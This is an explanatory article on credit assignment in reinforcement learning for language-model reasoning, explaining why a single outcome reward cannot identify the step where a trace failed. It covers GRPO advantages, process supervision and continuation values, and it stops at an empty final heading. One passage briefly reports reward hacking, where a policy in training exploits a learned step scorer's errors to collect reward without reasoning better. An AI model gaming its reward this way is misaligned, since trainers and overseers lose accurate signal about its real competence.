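# Why a Final Success Signal Cannot Show Where a Reasoning Chain Failed

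## What does an outcome reward say about the steps of a reasoning chain?

Large language models usually work through a hard problem in writing before giving an answer. A standard way to improve this ability is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Because the program checks only the final answer, its result doesn't show where a failed attempt went wrong.

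Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, illustrate their work with an algebra problem. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than three times its numerator; what is the numerator? The answer is 14. Here is an invented attempt that misses it:

1. Call the numerator x.
2. The denominator is then 3x − 7.
3. So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
4. Cross-multiplying gives 5x = 2(3x − 7).
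5. So 5x = 6x − 7.
6. So x = 7.

The algebra goes wrong in line 5, where the 2 should have multiplied the 7 as well. Lines 1 to 4 are correct, and line 6 follows correctly from line 5. Perhaps the attempt could still have been saved until line 6, because a solver who put 7 back into the fraction would have got 7/14, noticed that this is not 2/5, and gone back. The automatic checker compares 7 with 14 and returns 0. It would also return 0 if the mistake had been in line 2, with 7 − 3x as the denominator and 14/11 as the answer.

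A *trace* is the full attempt, from the first line to the answer. A *step* is one segment of the trace, and the experimenter chooses where each step begins and ends. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cuts each trace at five fixed token positions, where a token is a word or piece of a word that the model writes at one go. A *prefix* is the problem together with the trace up to and including a given step. The *policy* is the model, viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token or step. An *outcome reward* is a single score for a whole trace, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.

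A trainer would like to know the *advantage* of each step, which measures how much better or worse that step did than the policy's average from the same point. If V is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from a given prefix, and the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, then the advantage of a step is V after the step minus V before it. For example, if the policy would succeed nine times in ten after line 4 of the algebra attempt but only twice in ten after line 5, then line 5 has an advantage of −0.7. Deciding how much each step contributed to the outcome is called *credit assignment*. The outcome reward supplies only one number per trace, from which the trainer has to derive a number for every token.

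### How group-relative training spreads the reward

Many developers now do this with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate V at every token. GRPO does not use this second network. The trainer samples a group of traces for the same problem and scores each one 0 or 1. It then subtracts the group's mean from each trace's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result serves as the advantage of every token in that trace, and the update raises or lowers each token's probability accordingly.

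When rewards are 0 or 1 and k of the G traces in a group are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). In a group of 8, a conventional size, with 2 successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √12/8, or 0.433. Every token of a successful trace then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and every token of a failed trace gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

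If the algebra attempt above is one of the six failures, then lines 1 to 4 get −0.58 for being right and line 5 gets −0.58 for being wrong. The size of the penalty does change from group to group, but only with how the other traces did:

| Correct traces out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Each token of a success | Each token of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
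| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

The same trace, with its error in line 5, receives −0.38 per token in a group with one success and −2.65 in a group with seven. Some later variants leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would turn +1.73 and −0.58 into +0.75 and −0.25. This changes how much each problem counts in training, but lines 4 and 5 still receive the same value per token.

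Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive this uniform credit from the general theory. Because the reward arrives only at the end, the total reward still to come is the same at every token of a trace. Any difference between tokens would have to come from the baseline that the trainer subtracts. PPO subtracts an estimate of V at the current token, which changes as the trace goes well or badly. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which estimates V before the model has written anything. This baseline is the same throughout the trace, so every token gets the same advantage. They write that GRPO gives credit between traces "but no intra-rollout credit", where a rollout is one sampled trace.

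GRPO can still teach the model something about steps. Subtracting a baseline of this kind does not bias the direction of the update, so over enough traces the uniform credit still pushes the model towards higher accuracy. To see roughly how, suppose all eight traces in the group open with the same line. That line receives +1.73 twice and −0.58 six times, which adds up to zero. (The cancellation is exact only if the traces are equally long, since the formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each trace's contribution by its length.) A correct line that follows the same prefix in both successes and three of the failures receives a total of 3.46 − 1.73 = +1.73. But a correct line that occurs in only one trace, a failed one, receives −0.58, and no other trace in the group offsets it. Two long traces seldom share their wording for more than a few lines, so this probably happens to most correct lines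 in a long failed trace. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) argues that in traces of hundreds of steps the resulting noise can overwhelm the learning signal.

In the top and bottom rows of the table, the traces in a group all fail or all succeed, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick calculate that this happens to 44% of groups of 8 on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. On a set of Olympiad-level problems, Yang and colleagues found that more than 80% of groups contained no successes at the start of training. These traces may well contain long stretches of good work, but a trainer with only the outcomes cannot use any of it.

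### Outcome supervision and process supervision

*Outcome supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, while *process supervision* has a person or an automated judge give feedback on each intermediate step. Lightman and colleagues compare the information the two provide when the judge labels steps up to the first incorrect one. If the solution is correct throughout, both show that every step is correct. If the answer is wrong, both show that there is at least one mistake, and process supervision also shows where the first one is.

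That account assumes that a right answer means right steps, which is not always true. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often this assumption fails on grade-school word problems, with human annotators checking every step. They used reinforcement learning to train a 70-billion-parameter model directly on the correctness of its final answers, with no human-written solutions beyond five examples in its prompt. At best, 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer still contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Rewarding the model with the scores of a reward model trained on outcomes lowered the rate to 5.5%, so outcome labels could still help reduce wrong steps. Without a reward model, 23.5% of final answers were wrong with outcome supervision and 22.3% with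 process supervision, so a team that looked only at final answers would have had little reason to prefer either one.

*DeepSeekMath* describes versions of GRPO for both outcome and process feedback. In the process version, a separate model scores each step, the trainer normalizes the scores across the group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end of the trace. Suppose the normalized scores for the algebra attempt are +0.5 for each of lines 1 to 4, −2 for line 5 and −1 for line 6. Line 1 then gets an advantage of −1, line 4 gets −2.5, line 5 gets −3 and line 6 gets −1. The credit now varies along the trace and is lowest at the mistake in line 5. The four correct lines still get negative advantages, because each of their sums includes the scores for lines 5 and 6. The credit a step receives therefore depends on how the trainer combines the scores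 as well as on the scores themselves.

Developers use outcome rewards mostly because they are cheap and hard to exploit. A program can check a final answer by comparing two numbers, whereas Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate the checking of steps and hired people to do it. A learned step scorer is cheaper than a person, but *VeriGate* (2026) describes how a policy in training can exploit the scorer's systematic errors to collect reward without reasoning any better, which researchers call reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) cites the same concern as its reason for using no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, whether for outcomes or for steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for its long written reasoning, was trained using fixed rules that checked the answer and its format.

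### Who needs the position

The position of the mistake determines which tokens a trainer should change. In the algebra attempt, the trainer should make "6x − 7" less likely after line 4 and "6x − 14" more likely. Making "Call the numerator x" less likely is at best useless, and if it happens often enough, the model may learn to abandon good openings. Yang and colleagues connect penalizing correct and incorrect steps alike with growing verbosity and premature switching between approaches, which researchers have often observed in models trained on outcomes. A trainer who knows where the first mistake is can at least treat the two parts of a failed trace differently, as *Cliff* (2026) does when it gives the steps before the mistake a higher advantage than the steps after it.

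An overseer, meaning a person or program that has to decide whether to rely on a model's work, also needs to know where the reasoning failed. A wrong answer casts doubt on the whole trace, though most of it may be sound, and the overseer would like to know which claim to distrust. Uesato and colleagues worry more about bad reasoning that ends in the right answer. Anyone with an answer key can filter out traces with wrong answers, but this won't catch bad reasoning behind a right answer, which matters in settings such as teaching, where the student is there to learn the reasoning.

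The overseer may also want to restart the model from the last good point instead of from the beginning, which could save a lot of work. When Yang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, mark the first error in failed traces, more than 60% of these first errors came after the 50th step.

Restarting is not always enough, however. Yang and colleagues tested it on 334 problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Fresh attempts from just before the marked error succeeded 0.073% of the time, essentially the same as the 0.071% for attempts that continued from the erroneous step. When the model first compared its trace with a reference solution and replaced the bad step with a corrected one, the rate rose to 1.56%. In this test, knowing the error's position helped mainly by showing where to put a correction. The problems were far too hard for the model, so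 after a plain restart it presumably tended to repeat the mistake or make a new one soon after. Plain restarts might work better on easier problems.

Credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps led to an outcome, is much older than language models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, traces it to publications from 1961 and 1984. A chess player faces the same problem when trying to work out which move lost a long game. With language models, the sequence of steps can be much longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models that appeared between January 2024 and July 2026. Zhang puts a typical trace at about 500 tokens for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. When a model works as an agent, browsing the web or repairing software over many turns,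 a run can reach 100,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, still with one success or failure signal at the end.

Zhang regards uniform credit as a crude approximation that works for shorter traces but becomes less informative in long agent runs, where a decisive choice of tool and a trivial formatting step receive the same credit. Zhang's survey includes an estimate that the signal per action is about a hundred times weaker in a run of a hundred turns, but also a warning that no such multiplier holds in general. The warning seems the safer guide. Agent runs are also harder to resume partway through than mathematical solutions. An experimenter can feed half an algebra solution back into the model and let it continue, but a web page that an agent read at turn 30 may have changed since.

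## What does it mean for a chain to become unrecoverable at a step?

Restarting a model partway through a trace also lets an experimenter estimate V, the policy's chance of success from a given prefix. Researchers call V the *continuation value* of the prefix. V(0) is the value of the problem alone, V(1) is the value once the model has written step 1, and so on to the last step. To estimate V, the experimenter samples fresh completions from the prefix, called *continuations*, and calculates the fraction that end correctly.

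*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves that V is the expected final reward, given the prefix. V therefore equals the average of its values after each possible next step, weighted by the probability that the model writes that step. In the algebra attempt, suppose that after line 4 the model expands the bracket correctly seven times in eight and then always succeeds. One time in eight it writes "6x − 7" and then succeeds twice in ten. V after line 4 is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.9. Line 5 will either raise V by 0.1 or lower it by 0.7, and the average change is zero.

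A fall in V therefore compares a step with the other steps the model might have written instead. A true step lowers V if the model usually writes something better there, and a false step can leave V unchanged if the model usually notices and repairs the mistake. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this as updating on evidence. Each new token multiplies the odds of success by the share of successful continuations that have that token at that point, divided by the share of failing ones that do. In the algebra example, every failing continuation contains the wrong line but only one in 36 of the successful ones does, so the odds fall by a factor of 36, from 9:1 to 1:4.

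V is the average of its values after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the step is. Those values are never negative, so if V is zero, they are all zero, and V stays at zero whatever the model writes next. A low positive V can recover, though seldom by much. If V is 0.05, the chance that it ever climbs to 0.5 is at most one in ten, because otherwise the model would succeed more than 5% of the time. A model that samples its words at random usually has some small chance of getting back to the right answer, so in practice researchers call a prefix unrecoverable when V is below a small threshold.

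### Four candidates for the failing step

Suppose a model fails a problem in seven steps, and an experimenter samples 20 continuations from each prefix:

| After step | Successes out of 20 | Estimated V | Drop at this step | Highest V from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
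| 5 | 4 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Suppose also that step 1 misstates a number that the rest of the trace never uses. Researchers have defined the point of failure in at least four ways, and each definition gives a different step for this trace.

The *first local error* is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from the steps before it, whatever happens afterwards. Here that is step 1, which did not change V, since V is 0.60 both before and after it. Finding the first local error requires judging the text, as the labellers of Lightman and colleagues did, but does not require sampling continuations. In a short solution without backtracking, an error usually makes the final answer wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that this no longer holds when a model reflects and backtracks, because a later step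 may correct an earlier mistake.

Some failed traces also contain no error that a checker can find. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that only 32.9% of one model's failures contained a locatable false equation, and that about half of those had it in the first step. That leaves roughly 16% of failures with a correct beginning followed by an identifiable mistake. False equations are only one kind of error, though, and a model that misreads the question can fail without writing one.

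The *largest value drop* comes at step 2, where V falls by 0.35. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call this the decisive step. The drop at a step is simply its advantage with the sign reversed. If a trace ends with V at zero, its drops must add up to the starting value, because every value in between enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus:

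0 + 0.35 − 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.60

Each step then has a share of the loss. Step 2 has 58%, step 4 has 50%, and step 5 has −33% because it recovered some of the loss. A large drop does not require a false statement. In one software task, Shen and colleagues restarted an agent from points before and after a file search. It succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from before the search and in 0 of 32 from after it. The search stated nothing false, but it looked in the wrong class in the code.

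Another candidate is the *first step with the lowest estimated value*. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used it to choose which steps to train against. This criterion builds on the "first pit" in *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024), which is the first step from which none of four sampled completions succeeded. Hwang, Kim and colleagues note that such a step may be wrong, or the model may merely be unable to use it.

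In the table, this rule gives step 4, where all 20 continuations failed. But the four successes after step 5 all pass through the prefix that ends at step 4, so the model can reach the right answer from there. V(4) therefore cannot be zero, and the observed zero must be a sampling error. If V(4) were 0.10, all 20 continuations would fail about 12% of the time. The problem is worse with only four continuations, since a prefix with a value of 0.3 would appear unrecoverable 24% of the time.

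The *point of no return* is the first step from which V stays at or below a small threshold for the rest of the trace. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, call it the PIT step and define it as

the first t at which max{V(t), V(t+1), …, V(T)} ≤ 0.1,

where T is the last step. The final column of the table contains this maximum. It is 0.20 at step 5 and 0.05 at step 6, so the point of no return is step 6. Because the formula looks ahead, an isolated zero like the one at step 4 does not count if the trace recovers afterwards. For the same reason, nobody can apply the formula until the trace is complete. Subhnil and colleagues chose 0.1 so that one lucky success among 16 continuations, a rate of 0.0625, would not make a prefix count as recoverable.

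Shen and colleagues use a stricter version, which requires 95% confidence that V is at most 0.15 at the step in question and at every later step. One success in 20 is compatible with values of V up to about 0.20, so their rule would select step 7 instead of step 6.

The choice between these definitions also matters in real data. Subhnil and colleagues compared the last two on failed traces from a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model. Among traces that became unrecoverable partway through, the first step with the lowest estimated value was also the point of no return in only 15.4% of cases for the smaller model and 12.5% for the larger.

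The best definition depends on who is using it. An overseer who wants to know which claim to distrust needs the first local error. Someone deciding whether to abandon a run and restart needs the point of no return, which is also the closest of the four to the ordinary meaning of "unrecoverable". The largest drop is closest to what a trainer wants, because it is the step with the worst advantage. It is less clear who needs the first lowest value for its own sake. It seems to be an approximation of the point of no return that takes little compute, but it is inaccurate when there are few continuations.

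### Failed traces with no such step

The point of no return also divides failed traces into three kinds. In a *capability gap*, V stays at or below the threshold from the start. A second kind is recoverable until some step and unrecoverable from then on, like the example above. In a *near miss*, V is still above the threshold at the last prefix, but the model then gives a wrong answer.

Subhnil and colleagues counted these in 144,000 traces from each of two Qwen3 models, on 35,854 hard mathematics problems. They sampled 8 or 16 continuations at about 60% of the steps in every failed trace:

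| Kind of failed trace | 4B model (28,699 failures) | 8B model (24,871 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start (capability gap) | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| Recoverable until some step | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Recoverable to the end (near miss) | 5.2% | 8.6% |

More than half of the failed traces, then, contain no step at which they became unrecoverable, because the model was never likely to solve the problem and its mistakes along the way did little to lower its chances. The near misses contain no such step either, since a new attempt at the last part of the trace would often have succeeded. Most of these traces had been going well. In one held-out set, 722 of the 4B model's 1,221 near misses had reached a value above 0.75 at some point.

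Localization makes sense for the traces in the middle row, but even there the phrase "point of no return" can overstate the change. In the same held-out set, about a third of the 4B model's traces in this row never had a value above 0.25 at any tested prefix. They were recoverable, but the model was still likely to fail.

The shares depend somewhat on the measurement. Moving the threshold between 0.05 and 0.10 changes them by less than two percentage points, but sampling more continuations can change how individual traces are classified. Subhnil and colleagues classified 815 traces as recoverable until some step, then classified them again using a collection with twice as many continuations per prefix. 84 traces changed category, 76 of them to capability gaps.

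Chains tend to become unrecoverable late. The median point was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75% for the 8B model. First errors seem to come much earlier. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro judge each paragraph of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on competition problems, and people checked the judgments. Over 85% of the switches from valid to invalid reasoning came in the first 30% of the trace. The models and problems differ, so subtracting one figure from the other would not reliably measure the gap, but we would expect a long gap between the first error and the unrecoverable step in models that often revise their work.

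Zhu and colleagues also sampled new continuations from the last valid paragraph before the error. At least one continuation reached the right answer in a little over 20% of the failed traces, but none did in the rest, even though the judge considered the prefix sound. Some of the remaining traces had presumably become unrecoverable before they contained anything false, or had never been recoverable.

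### Sudden loss and gradual erosion

Sometimes a single step ruins a trace. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model correctly writes that at a = 0, sin²x = 0. It then gives x = 0 as the only solution, although the sine is zero at every multiple of π. V falls by 0.992 at this step, from near-certain success to near-certain failure. In a case like this, the choice of definition hardly matters, because the first local error, the largest drop, the first lowest value and the point of no return will usually all be the same step.

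At the other extreme, each step of a ten-step trace might lower V by 0.06, from 0.60 to zero. All ten drops are equal, so the largest drop doesn't single out a step. The point of no return is step 9 with a threshold of 0.1 and step 8 with a threshold of 0.15, but neither step contributed more to the failure than any other.

Shen and colleagues call the two shapes *cliff* and *erosion*. A run is a cliff if one step accounts for at least half of the sum of its positive drops in V, and erosion otherwise. They selected software tasks that an agent solved in some attempts but not in others, and measured V along its failed runs. Of 47 failed runs, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. For a second, weaker agent, 20 were cliffs and 40 were erosion. The proportions may differ for mathematical traces, although Subhnil and colleagues found that V was usually already low at the last recoverable prefix,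 which suggests that gradual loss is also common in mathematics.

Noise makes failures look more gradual than they are. In the seven-step example, the positive drops add up to 0.85, and the largest is 0.35, or 41% of the total, so the trace counts as erosion. But the total includes the fall to the spurious zero at step 4. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by first fitting the closest curve that never rises. Here the fit replaces the values at steps 2 and 3 with their average, 0.275, and those at steps 4 and 5 with 0.10. The drops now add up to 0.60, and the largest is 0.325, so the trace counts as a cliff, with 54% of the loss at step 2. Smoothing would also move the point of no return from step 6 to step 4, where V is now exactly at the threshold. However, it erases real recoveries along with false ones.

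When the loss is gradual, it can't be located at a single failing step. Each step's share of the loss and the value of V at any given prefix still make sense, and a trainer could use either one without blaming a particular step.

### Unrecoverable for this model

Recoverability could also be defined independently of the model. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study puzzles with exact rules, where a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from what the model has established. If none is, the state is dead. In one puzzle, the player must make 24 from four numbers. Given four sixes, a player who divides 6 by 6 is left with 1, 6 and 6, which cannot make 24, so that state is dead. V may still be high there, because a language model can write "let me start again" and go back to the four sixes. V can also be close to zero when a solution is still reachable, if the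 model cannot find it.

Reinforcement learning has a similar concept called a dead end. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines it as a state from which failure is inevitable, though many steps may pass before the failure becomes visible. A low V is a weaker condition, because it means only that one policy rarely succeeds from that prefix.

Changing how the policy samples can move the point of no return. Setlur and colleagues, for example, measured values for a policy that takes the best of five samples. If a checker always picks a correct sample when there is one, a prefix with a value of 0.05 for one sample has a value of 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 for five. In the seven-step example, step 6 would then be recoverable, and the point of no return would move to step 7.

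Whether a chain can recover also depends on the form of the conversation. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, tested ten prefixes along each of several failed competition solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model, with 16 continuations from each prefix. In the traces they show, V started high, then dropped sharply and stayed low. Adding "Wait" or a longer instruction to try another way to the end of the model's own text made little difference. But when they sent the same words as a new user message, the success rate rose substantially. The model and the retained reasoning hadn't changed, so the prefixes had been unrecoverable only when the model was continuing its own text.

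Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, found something similar for whole problems. They took 1,423 problems that small models had failed at least once and tried several remedies, such as blending the model's predictions with those of an earlier version of itself. Sampling again was enough for 43% of the problems. For another 37.1%, sampling again failed at least half the time and some other remedy did better. Nothing they tried worked for the remaining 20%. A problem that seems unsolvable under repeated sampling may therefore need only a modest change to the policy. Since training also changes the policy, a point of no return measured at the start of training may be out of date by the end.

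The token budget also affects V. Shen and colleagues give each continuation only the steps that the original run had left, so V falls partly because fewer steps remain. When they repeated the measurement with the full budget on ten runs, the largest drop in V stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and moved later in the other four. For the weaker agent, which often ran out of steps, it moved later in all ten.

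Subhnil and colleagues allowed the original traces about 16,000 tokens but stopped every continuation at 4,096. A continuation from an early prefix can therefore run out of tokens before reaching an answer that the full trace could have reached. V measured this way no longer has to equal the average of its value at the next step, and a genuine zero early in the trace can be followed by a higher value later. The model may also be able to solve some of the problems in the capability-gap row, but only at greater length.

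## Why can one success signal not identify that step?

Suppose a trainer wants to find the point of no return, or *fatal step*, in one failed trace, and the only evidence is an outcome reward of 0. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the same problem for a 200-token solution with a wrong answer, and notes that the final reward does not answer the question. The argument for this has three premises.

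1. A failed trace of T steps is compatible with T hypotheses: "step 1 was fatal", "step 2 was fatal", and so on up to step T. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats the first local error in much the same way, as an unknown position from 1 to T, with the extra value T + 1 for a trace that has no error.
2. Each hypothesis predicts failure with certainty, because that is what "fatal" means. *Who is Introducing the Failure* (2025), which studies systems of several cooperating agents, similarly defines a decisive error as an action after which the system inevitably fails.
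3. Evidence changes the relative probability of two hypotheses only if one of them predicted it more strongly than the other.

The third premise is Bayes' rule. For any two steps j and k,

P(j fatal | failure) / P(k fatal | failure) = [P(failure | j fatal) / P(failure | k fatal)] × [P(j fatal) / P(k fatal)].

Both probabilities in the first bracket are 1, so the failure leaves the ratio unchanged. Any preference for one step over another must come from a *prior* (the probabilities someone held before seeing the outcome) or from other evidence.

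Suppose someone skims the six-line algebra attempt before the program grades it. They think there is a 50% chance that it is sound, a 25% chance that line 5 is fatal, and a 5% chance for each of the other five lines. A score of 0 rules out a sound attempt, so line 5 rises to 50% and each of the others to 10%. Every line is twice as suspect as before, but line 5 is still five times as suspect as any other.

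Premise 2 is slightly too strong for the working definition, which calls a step fatal if V is at most 0.1 from there on. Failure is then at least 90% likely rather than certain, so observing it can change the ratio of two steps' probabilities of being the fatal one by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

Premise 2 can be further from true for the first local error. Suppose a model repairs 60% of its errors in step 1 but only 10% of its errors in step 6, and someone who has not read the trace thinks its one error is equally likely to be in either step. An error leads to failure 40% of the time in step 1 and 90% of the time in step 6, so after a failure, step 6 is more than twice as likely as step 1 to contain the error. But this inference depends on the repair rates, which nobody can work out from the 0.

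### Counting the bits

Identifying one of 64 equally likely steps takes six bits of information, because halving 64 candidates six times leaves one. An outcome reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit.

The signal usually carries less than one bit, because it averages one bit only when the model succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.72 bits at a success rate of 80% and 0.29 bits at 5%. An expected failure provides very little information. If 95% of attempts fail, a 0 carries only 0.07 bits. Lightman and colleagues make a similar point about hard problems, where most of a model's solutions contain an error somewhere, so one more negative label adds little.

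The outcome's one bit separates success from failure, but it is 0 whichever step was fatal, so it gives no information about the position to someone who already knows that the trace failed. This argument from likelihoods is stronger than the bit count. Naming the fatal step in a two-step trace takes only one bit, so the count alone would not rule out identifying it from the outcome. The answer to a different yes-or-no question, such as whether the model could still have succeeded after step 32 of 64, would provide a full bit about the position.

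Sampling a group of traces doesn't get around this. Eight outcomes carry up to eight bits, but seven of them are about other traces.

### Two worlds with the same success rate

Perhaps the trainer could collect more outcomes. Suppose a model solves problems in four steps, and a broken step always ruins the answer. In world A only step 1 ever breaks, and in world B only step 4 does, in both cases with probability 0.2.

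| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Step that can break | 1 | 4 |
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| V after steps 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 of a failed trace | 0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0 |

A trainer who sees only the outcomes can't tell which of the two worlds this is. Any particular sequence of 800 successes and 200 failures has probability 0.8⁸⁰⁰ × 0.2²⁰⁰ in both. Every other sequence is also equally likely in both, so even a million attempts should not change the trainer's relative confidence in the two worlds. Data *identify* a quantity when their distribution is compatible with only one value of that quantity. Here at least two values are compatible, so the success rate does not identify the step that breaks.

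There are infinitely many such worlds. If the four steps break independently with probabilities q₁ to q₄, the success rate is (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)(1 − q₄). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives one equation with four unknowns. For example, every step could also break about 5.4% of the time.

*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) treats reasoning chains and factory lines as the same problem, since a final inspection can show that a product is defective without showing which stage caused the defect. Telling two hypotheses apart takes more observed outcomes when their predictions are more similar. Worlds A and B predict exactly the same outcomes, so no number of observations can distinguish them. A trainer who also keeps the text of each trace has more evidence, because some ways of writing a step may succeed more often than others. Fresh continuations from step 2 of a failed trace would also help,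 because they would never succeed in world A but would succeed 80% of the time in world B.

When a model acts as an agent, the record may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a pair of worlds that differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. Suppose a web page has two equally common layouts that the agent's log doesn't record. The agent always clicks the left button on the first layout and the right button on the second, and it always succeeds. In one world, the left button works on both layouts and the right button only on the second, so always clicking left would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always clicking right. In the other world, the right button works on both and the left only on the first, so always clicking left would succeed 50 percentage points less often. The log contains the same clicks and successes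 in both worlds.

A written solution mostly avoids this problem because the prefix contains nearly everything the rest of the trace depends on. Worlds A and B have no such hidden state, yet their outcomes still don't identify the step.

### Failures without a single fatal step

So far we have assumed that one of the T hypotheses is true. In the traces that Subhnil and colleagues classified, this held for only about 39% of failures. The others were capability gaps or near misses, which also score 0. Spreading the 39% evenly over a 64-step trace gives each step a 0.6% chance of being fatal.

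The 0 gives some evidence about the kind of failure. If V is 0.75 at the last prefix of a trace, only a quarter of continuations from there fail. Failure is therefore four times as likely if some step was fatal as it is in this kind of near miss. But the 0 barely distinguishes a fatal step from a capability gap, since both lead to failure at least 90% of the time.

These distinctions matter because different failures need different responses. *CAPO* (2025) compares two wrong solutions. One has sound logic but an off-by-one error at the end, and the other uses an irrelevant strategy from the start. A binary reward penalizes both equally, although the first probably needs a small correction and the second may have no good prefix to return to.

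Sometimes several steps cause a failure together. Suppose a calculation should give exactly 14, and the model rounds its result to a whole number at the end. It mistakenly drops 0.3 in step 2 and another 0.3 in step 5. Either slip alone would leave 13.7, which rounds to 14, but together they leave 13.4, which rounds to 13. Correcting either step would have saved the answer. If each slip had been 0.6, correcting only one would have left 13.4, which still rounds to 13. So "the step whose correction would have saved the trace" could be either of two steps in the first case and does not exist in the second.

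The definitions based on V still select a step here, but for a somewhat arbitrary reason. Suppose the model makes each 0.3 slip half the time, independently of the other. V is 0.75 at the start, 0.5 after the first slip and 0 after the second. Step 5 therefore has the largest drop and is the point of no return, but only because it comes later. If the model had done the two parts of the calculation in the opposite order, the definitions would have selected the other slip. Step 5 is where success became impossible, but it's misleading to call it the step responsible, because the two slips contributed equally.

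For this reason, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a set of steps instead of a single one. A step belongs to the set if it was an error given what came before, was not corrected later, and contributed to the failure, even if correcting it would not have been enough to rescue the task. This definition covers the slips in the rounding example, but someone still has to judge what counts as contributing.

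People may also disagree about what the agent should have done. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 289 logs from multi-agent systems and had three screened experts mark every step they thought led to failure. The experts disagreed in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst faults the agents for starting with code instead of a web search, while another considers code a reasonable start and blames a different step. Some of the disagreement may be human error. Sampling continuations could settle a dispute about the point of no return, but not one about which strategy the agents should have used.

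### When one outcome does determine the step

A single 0 can identify the fatal step if other knowledge has already ruled out every other step. In a trace with only one step, for example, that step was fatal if the model had a reasonable chance of success before it and the answer is wrong after it. An experimenter could always treat a whole trace as one step, but identifying that step would not help a trainer find where in the trace the reasoning failed.

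Knowing how the process can fail also makes it possible to identify the failed step. Only step 1 can fail in world A, so anyone who knows they are in world A can conclude from a single 0 that step 1 failed.

The third case is elimination. Emadi models the outcome as the product of the step labels, each 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. If a checker has confirmed every line of the algebra attempt except line 5, all the other labels are 1, so the outcome equals the label of line 5. A reward of 0 then shows that line 5 is wrong.

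But most of the information comes from the checker. In a 64-step trace, the checker would have to verify 63 steps before the outcome could show whether the remaining one was valid. If each verification were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, all 63 would be right only 53% of the time. This method also requires the product rule, which doesn't hold for models that repair their own mistakes or fail without writing anything invalid. Even when the rule holds, elimination finds the invalid step, which may not be the step where V fell.

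When no step has been verified, a trainer must know which step is wrong before assigning blame, but the purpose of assigning blame is to train a model that recognizes wrong steps. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* calls this a chicken-and-egg dilemma. Resolving it requires an additional assumption about how step errors produce outcomes.

### What a reader adds

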